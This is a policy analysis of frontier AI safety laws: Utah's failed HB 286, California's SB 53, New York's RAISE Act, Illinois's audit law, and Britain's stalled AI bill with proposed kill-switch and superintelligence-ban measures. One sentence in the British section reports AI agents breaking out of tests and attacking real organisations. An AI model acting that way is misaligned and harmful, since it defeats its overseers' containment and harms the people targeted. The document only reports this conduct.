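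Blackburn led the fight against the moratorium, but she was willing to compromise on a national law, which she wanted only if it had protections of its own. Her December 2025 plan would have required risk assessments, transparency reports and measures to reduce catastrophic risk. On 18 March, two days before the White House published its framework, she released a draft of the Trump America AI Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the draft broadly matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and it would have repealed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts.

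Hawley went further than Blackburn on AI safety. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to join a federal testing programme before release. He also wanted to ban AI companions for children. When a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making addictive products, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant", while Kat Cammack, a House Republican from Florida, played it down, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. Child safety had much broader support in Congress than AI safety. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act had 75 co-sponsors from both parties.

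Republican officials in the states mostly defended their right to legislate. DeSantis backed a Florida bill that would have given parents controls over their children's use of AI and stopped AI systems from using people's likenesses without permission. It passed the state Senate easily but failed in the House, according to the Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that resistance from the Trump administration had stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri. In a Quinnipiac poll it cited, about six in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats wanted more government involvement in AI.

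Much of the Republican opposition to preemption was about protecting laws like DeSantis's bill, which was not an AI safety proposal. A Republican could object to the federal government overriding a state's chatbot law and still think that states should not regulate frontier models. Utah's HB 286 covered both chatbots and frontier models, so its fate is better evidence of which state AI laws Republicans would accept.

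### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, had managed a team at Google that helped companies use an early AI model. He told the Associated Press that the experience had convinced him that large technology companies cared more about profit than about people. In January 2026 he introduced HB 286, a transparency law with many of the same features as California's SB 53. In the version that a House committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the main duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations. Such a company had to:

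- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined much as in the FRONTIER Act, and describe how it used outsiders to assess them;
- publish and follow a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger;
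- send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models it used internally.

The bill also protected whistleblowers. Its maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation, the same as SB 53's maximum, and $3 million for each later one.

Fiefia presented HB 286 mainly as a child safety bill. On the House floor he spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose family sued OpenAI. This emphasis made political sense in Utah, but most of the bill's duties for developers concerned catastrophic risk.

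The committee approved the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent or not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). Over the next two weeks White House officials repeatedly urged Fiefia to drop it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (The White House, 2026), called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda" and gave no legal or technical reasons.

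The state House did not hold a final vote on the bill, and on 6 March it filed the bill among those that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The bill never reached the state Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it died there. That error may have arisen because the memo went to a Senate leader. The legislative record does not show that Fiefia withdrew the bill.

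Sources also disagree on the order of events. The House had "circled" the bill, meaning it postponed debate without rejecting it. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that House majority leader Casey Snider made the motion to do so days after the memo. The action log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the postponement to 5 February, a week before the memo. If the log is right, the memo cannot have caused the postponement, though the earlier calls to Fiefia might have. The memo more likely helped keep the bill from coming back for debate.

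Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of Utah's House, said he could understand the White House's worry about states telling the federal government what to do on national security, according to Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored HB 286 in the Senate, also said that the White House had raised national security, but he didn't explain how the bill threatened it. The bill allowed companies to redact anything necessary to protect national security, which addresses at least part of that concern.

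Schultz also promised that the House would pass another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, and it did. That bill would require chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person, and would ban chatbots from encouraging them to harm themselves. Republican leaders in Utah were comfortable regulating a product that children use, but not the development of the technology. Fiefia replied that HB 286 did not regulate development and only made companies explain how they would keep people safe. He was right that HB 286 would not have let the state stop or change a model, but it went further than an ordinary product rule because companies would have had to report on models that they used only internally.

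The child protection plan did not save the bill, despite Sacks's promise about child safety laws. Combining child safety with catastrophic risk may even have backfired by giving the White House a reason to oppose the child safety clauses too, but this is hard to tell because the memo did not say which clauses were "unfixable".

Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, defended the state's right to act. In KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he distinguished between developing a model to compete with China and selling sexualised chatbots to children in Utah, and he seemed willing to leave the first alone. This reasoning helped the child safety part of HB 286 more than the rest. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that by September Cox was asking Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection,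 while Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX".

### Fiefia's primary

Fiefia was meanwhile running for the state Senate against a sitting Republican, Dan McCay, who was glad that HB 286 had failed. McCay said that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society, and that the bill would have driven AI companies out of Utah. He also pointed out that the bill went well beyond child safety. On 23 June Fiefia won the primary with 69.5% of the vote, 7,038 to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026).

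McCay's defeat had several possible causes besides HB 286. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), he blamed high prices and his sponsorship of about $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. A political consultant blamed his support for changing the state flag. Fiefia said that voters had talked to him most about the cost of living, growth and protecting children online. Two other prominent Republican legislators also lost that night, including the Senate president, Stuart Adams, who had backed an unpopular data centre (KUER, *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, 2026).

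Fiefia made AI regulation a centrepiece of his campaign and said openly that Trump was wrong about it, and Republican primary voters still chose him by more than two to one. Other Republican legislators might conclude that they can defy Trump and sponsor a bill like HB 286 without losing their seats. The result is weaker evidence that such a bill would win them votes, because Fiefia campaigned on protecting children and few voters seem to have asked about catastrophic risk.

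A week before the primary, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in the Great American AI Act, a draft US House bill. By late November he was a senator-elect, and Congress was considering another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that could prevent Utah from enacting the catastrophic-risk part of HB 286.

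## Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Democratic governors of California, New York and Illinois signed the first three state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of them bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have.

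### The report behind SB 53

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published the final version in June 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length in its analysis of SB 53. The group argued that developers know the most about what their models can do, so policymakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. It gave the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also favoured incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of developers' safety work.

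Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that until July the bill contained little more than whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The state Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it, but it did not yet include rules on safety plans. Wiener added those on 8 July, three weeks after the report came out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to go ahead.

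The new duties addressed many of the same subjects as SB 1047 but required less. For example, the Assembly privacy committee's July amendments required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down their models, whereas SB 1047 had required them to be able to do so. According to the committee's analysis, the bill set no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks.

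A published plan still has some legal force, because a developer that breaks its own plan breaks the law. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model, then skips a test to meet a deadline. Another promises only a short internal review and carries it out. Only the first has broken the law, even if its models are much safer. Such a law gives developers a reason to promise less, though a plan that promises little may attract criticism because anyone can read it.

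### What changed in August and September 2025

The July amendments also added the annual audits, which would have started only in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, as it had with SB 1047 a year earlier. The committee decides in private which bills on the file may proceed, and it had about 260 others to consider, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It released SB 53 on 29 August by 11 votes to 1. The next version, dated 2 September, did not include the audits.

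A longer rewrite on 5 September raised the revenue threshold, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and narrowed what developers had to report. The July draft had required them to report any theft of a model's weights, but the new text covered only thefts that led to death or injury. A developer could therefore discover that a foreign government had copied its best model and have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a theft matters before anyone gets hurt because someone who fully controls a model can train away its safeguards.

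Contractors, including many of the outside experts who test models, lost their whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The rewrite made the bill stricter in two ways. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, questioned the higher figure. It also required every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, to publish a few facts about each new model and report critical incidents. However, the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

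It is hard to tell who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual changes. By contrast, one of the sponsors of SB 1047 had published a reason for each amendment to that bill.

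Several of the cuts match what trade groups had wanted. The expert report that Newsom commissioned had favoured outside evaluation, so it cannot explain why the audits were removed. On this point the final bill was weaker than the report's advice.

### The votes and reactions in California

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Matching names to parties gives 55 Democrats and four Republicans in favour in the Assembly. The other 21 members, 16 of them Republicans, voted no or did not vote. A year earlier, 46 Democrats and two Republicans had voted for SB 1047. The 2024 election had changed some of the members, but SB 53, the narrower bill, clearly had more support among Democrats.

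One of the four Republicans, Diane Dixon of Newport Beach, had asked Wiener at a hearing how legislators could know the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction than this "very light touch" bill.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without the law, companies might cut back their safety programmes as competition grew. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international rules as complying with California's. The law partly does so by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict. Google took no public position, and Meta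 set up a political fund to resist regulation.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They objected that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had a point, and the expert report had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But they also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error.

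Critics thought the fine was far too small. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for an incident that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. The comparison is a little misleading, because SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow their plan, and for misleading statements about risk. A developer that honestly made all the required disclosures and followed a poor plan would owe nothing under SB 53, regardless of how many people died.

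Newsom signed the law on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026.

### New York's release ban

By then, New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The March 2025 Senate draft, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual independent audits from the start and protected whistleblowers.

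The sponsors narrowed the bill before the vote. The 9 June version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) kept the release ban but dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections. In the March version, the maximum fine was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. The June version set fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million instead. This mostly helped the largest companies, because it lowered the maximums for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised them for those that had spent less. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million, while for one that had spent $120 million it rose from $6 million to $10 million.

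The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Republicans held about a third of the seats, so most of them must have supported it. Two of the 13 listed sponsors, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were Republicans. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes described the bill as the kind of safeguard people would expect of any company "working on a potentially dangerous product".

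### How Hochul changed the bill after it passed

New York governors can get changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. The governor tells the sponsors which changes would avoid a veto. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor, threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless she could replace its whole text with California's law. Bores, who was also running for Congress, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions.

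Hochul signed the original June text on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. It was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendments on 27 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (Bill S8828)* (2026). New York therefore seems to have formally banned the release of unreasonably risky models for the eight days between those dates.

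The agreed text of the amendments, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that contained the ban and replaces it with one that has no similar ban. A large developer still may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only has to give details such as the developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

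The maximum penalties for other violations fell by 90%, to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The June text also allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the new article does not mention injunctions. State officials lost the right to see most of what developers redact from their safety plans.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. The June version of the bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the text agreed in December, they have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. In September, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute had praised New York for covering thefts that had not yet caused such harm. The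 San Francisco Public Press had also suggested, before the December deal weakened the bill, that it might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

The agreed text narrowed the bill's coverage in some ways and widened it in others. Under the June text, a start-up that had spent $300 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations but earned only $80 million a year would have had every duty, including the release ban, because it had spent more than $100 million. Under the agreed text, it would have only the basic duties, because its revenue is below $500 million, and would face no fine for failing to report an incident. The agreed text also leaves out some smaller models, trained to imitate a frontier model, that the June text covered. But it lowers the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50, as in California.

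Bores and Gounardes did gain a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which California has no equivalent of. The office will receive the reports, and large developers will pay its costs. It can write rules and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the act lists. California's legislature had refused to give its attorney general a similar power to widen coverage. If the New York office has capable staff, it could matter more than whether the fine is $1 million or $10 million, because companies that earn over $500 million a year can afford either.

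### Illinois and the independent audit

Illinois lawmakers largely modelled SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on the California and New York laws. They also required large developers to hire an independent outside body every year to audit their compliance, a requirement both other states had considered and dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California's draft would have required.

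The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026), and the House also passed it. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

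Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, argued for outside checks. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to Anintent, which took the quote from another website. A compliance audit only partly answers his complaint. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a promised test, but the developer still chooses most of what it promises. In the earlier example, the auditor would catch the company that skipped its outside test but pass the one with the short internal review.

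The audit could still affect people well beyond Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state, so an Illinois audit would probably examine the same plan the developer publishes in California and New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", though a federal law could displace them.

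The table compares the three laws and the main earlier versions of the first two.

| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $100 million | The same, but revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 |
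| Main duties | Publish a safety plan, risk assessments for new models and assessments of internal use | Publish and follow a plan; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state confidential summaries on internal use | Publish a plan; put safeguards in place; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | As in SB 53, plus filing a disclosure statement and paying the new office's costs | Publish and follow a plan; provide confidential channels for whistleblowers |
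| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None | None; every year in the March draft | None | Every year from 2028 |
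| Start | January 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits later |

The dates for Illinois come from Wilson Sonsini (2026) and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Did every state weaken the idea?

All three laws are weaker than SB 1047, because none of them limits which models a developer may release. California and New York each ended up with a weaker law than their own legislators had been willing to support. In California, the Assembly privacy committee approved SB 53 without a dissenting vote when its amendments included audits, and in New York, both chambers passed the release ban. The most important cuts came later, in a closed committee stage and in private talks with the sponsors, and in New York the governor demanded them. Illinois, by contrast, passed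 a stricter law than the two it was modeled on.

Concern for the state's economy could again explain Newsom's caution, since the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that SB 53 would cover, all in the Bay Area. Pritzker had much less reason for such concern, because none of the five has its headquarters in Illinois. None is based in New York either, yet Hochul insisted on cuts to the state's bill. She may have cared more about keeping the states' rules alike, which would fit her reported demand to use California's text.

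Party affiliation explains even less. Democrats sponsored all three laws and Democratic governors signed them, but Democrats also made or accepted the main cuts. Republican legislators in New York and Illinois mostly voted in favour, while in California most Assembly Republicans voted against SB 53 or did not vote.

### Did California's weak law help the later ones?

Supporters of a modest first law can point to Illinois. California already required large developers to publish safety plans when Illinois legislators voted on SB 315, so the bill required less new work than it would have without California's law. Its sponsors could copy definitions that companies and their lawyers already knew. They also had only one addition to defend, and it was easy to explain, which may be one reason the Senate vote was so lopsided.

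New York is evidence against this view. Its legislature passed the release ban in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Hochul could threaten to replace the bill's text with California's only because Newsom had signed SB 53 in the meantime, which gave her a ready-made alternative to the release ban. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act altogether, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so California's law may have saved New York's as well as weakened it.

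Woodside had suggested another way in which a transparency law could lead to stronger ones. He called it "evidence-generating policy", meaning that the reports would reveal which harms were real and help legislators decide what to regulate next. That cannot have helped much in Illinois, where legislators could borrow California's wording but had very little evidence of how well it worked. When the Illinois Senate voted, California's law had been in force for less than five months, and California's first public summary of incidents was not due until January 2027.

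## Government bills in Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea, 2022 to 2026

In the US Congress and state legislatures, members can introduce AI bills that party leaders dislike, and these sometimes pass. That is much harder in Britain, Canada and Australia, where ministers write nearly all the bills that become law. South Korea's government has less control over legislation, because voters elect the president separately and a rival party may hold a majority in the National Assembly. Yet South Korea passed a law on the safety of large AI models in December 2024, while governments in the other three countries proposed binding rules and then left them unfinished.

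### Labour's promise in Britain

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government wanted to manage AI without a new law. In its white paper of March 2023, it asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply general principles in their own fields. The government aimed to avoid blanket rules for all AI technologies, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Governance*. That November, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments warned of possible catastrophic harm from advanced AI. He also founded the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. Developers gave it access voluntarily, and it had no power to require access or stop a release.

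Parliamentary committees wanted somewhat more. A House of Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, although a speaker for the committee also warned in debate against excluding small developers (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee backed the use of existing regulators but advised the next government to be ready to legislate if that failed (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*).

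Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). This was an AI safety proposal because it targeted frontier developers rather than the many businesses that use AI. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. By convention, the House of Lords doesn't block a bill that the winning party promised in its manifesto, so Labour could have passed the regulation without other parties' support.

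A King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and sets out the government's bills. In the first one after the election, on 17 July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This wording was more tentative than the manifesto's, and the list of bills did not include one on AI. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by the spring of 2026.

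The session lasted almost two years, so the next King's Speech came in May 2026. It announced 37 bills, according to LabourList's *King's Speech* (2026), but none was an AI bill, although the government had promised to put new duties on developers. The main measure affecting AI was in the Regulating for Growth Bill and was meant to make existing rules easier to deal with. It would create "sandboxes" where companies can test products under controlled conditions. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that existing rules were slowing the adoption of AI products.

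### The reasons for delay

Ministers never formally withdrew the promise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the fullest defence of the delay in July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He argued that Britain was the only country outside the United States whose government could test the main American models before release. He said that companies cooperated because the AI Security Institute was good at testing, and that he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained such access by law. He did not rule out legislation, but he wanted evidence that it would work better.

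Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, replied that the institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model and had published only interim results for two recent Anthropic models after a shortened testing period. Narayan said the institute had evaluated all the main recent models, but he called its access "very tenuous" and agreed that Britain could not stop a release. The committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks. By October the institute had "once again" received early access to major American models, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

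That interruption weakens Narayan's case, because it shows that voluntary access can disappear when Britain most needs it. A British law could not have forced the US government to allow access either, but it could have required any developer selling in Britain to publish a safety plan and report incidents, much as California's law does. Those duties don't depend on early access to the model.

Ministers also argued that a national law could do little about models developed abroad. In early December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that no single country could pass a law to pause frontier development, according to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*. He was right about a pause, because American and Chinese companies could continue development at home. But Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation rather than a pause, and the EU already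 regulates American developers that offer their models in Europe.

Narayan made a weaker argument at Labour's conference that autumn, saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but copyright law lets a developer with licences for all its data train any model, however dangerous.

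Other explanations come from outside the government. An article in LabourList blamed "competing priorities", which is plausible for the first session but less so for a second one with 37 bills. *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen's article in the Labour-left magazine Chartist, blamed the influence of large American technology companies and Labour's hopes for growth. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, had suggested ministers wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly to keep the institute's access to American models. His suggestion fits Narayan's emphasis on access. It would also mean that the institute, which Sunak founded to prepare Britain for dangerous AI, had become a reason not to regulate it.

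Changes of minister made delay easier, because each new minister inherited a promise without a draft bill. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that Liz Kendall was replacing Peter Kyle as technology secretary and that the government had still not published a consultation. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the technology department was later abolished.

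### ControlAI and the members who wanted a law

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has sought support from MPs and peers of all parties. By December 2025, more than 100 of them, roughly 7% of the two Houses, had backed its call for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, helped lead the call. Jonathan Berry, AI minister under Sunak, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for the most powerful models, including requirements for testing and off switches.

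The campaign then moved from a general statement to legislation. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's backing, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and they could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler of Labour and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne.

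The amendment's reach would have been limited because Britain has only a small share of the world's data centres. The minister could not have switched off a model running in Texas, for example. The amendment would have been more useful against an attack run from British computers, one of ControlAI's own examples. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers later called for similar powers, but the government rejected the idea.

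Sobel also introduced a private member's bill, which is proposed by a member rather than the government. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging Britain's security. The bill would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors" to such systems. The definition of superintelligence avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but it could cover a fairly narrow hacking tool, and a developer might not know what its model could do until after building it.

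More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban in September 2026. The government said the ban was the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November, but private members' bills seldom pass without the government's help. An earlier private member's bill, from the Conservative peer Chris Holmes, would have created a single AI regulator. It passed the Lords in 2024 but expired when Sunak called the election.

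ControlAI's supporters include people who could be effective advocates inside a government, but many of the most prominent had already left office. Berry called for binding rules only after his party lost power, and Jones publicly pressed Burnham for international rules after leaving the cabinet. Former ministers may have learned something in office that worried them. They are also no longer responsible for investment and relations with Washington, and no longer have to defend a colleague's policy.

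Public opinion also favoured the campaign. City AM cited YouGov polling in which almost four in five people supported a UK AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to obtain approval before training frontier models. People supported these policies when a pollster described them, but that doesn't show they would change their vote over the issue.

### The parties and the cyber bill in late 2026

The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he became prime minister. That changed over the autumn, after American companies' AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real organisations. Burnham told the United Nations in September that elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about AI. British officials also warned developers that the government could legislate if companies were not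 open about new models. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In mid-October the government added a clause to the cyber bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This went further than most of the government's speeches had suggested. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model, so coverage would depend on who used the model rather than on how much computation went into training it.

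Smith's opinion piece opposes the clause. Its best objection is that the government introduced the powers at the last main stage for amendments, which left very little time to examine them. The article also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models. It cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so something else must have caused the 7%. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a more useful guide to how such a law might affect releases, though other European rules probably account for part of it.

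The clause could give ministers more power over frontier developers than California's transparency law gives its governor. But the manifesto had promised duties on the companies, and the clause would leave ministers to decide whether to require tests. The bill had not passed by 1 December, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out Burnham's plans after a serious cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham wanted an international agreement under which humans stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check their work, and the technology is kept from bad actors. He announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and defending against attacks. He did not announce an AI bill, and the statement described what the cyber bill would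 do for hospitals, energy and water but did not mention the clause on AI developers.

Much of this resembles the US state laws. Burnham wants other countries to agree to it at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI, so the United States, which has most of the leading developers, looks unlikely to join an agreement.

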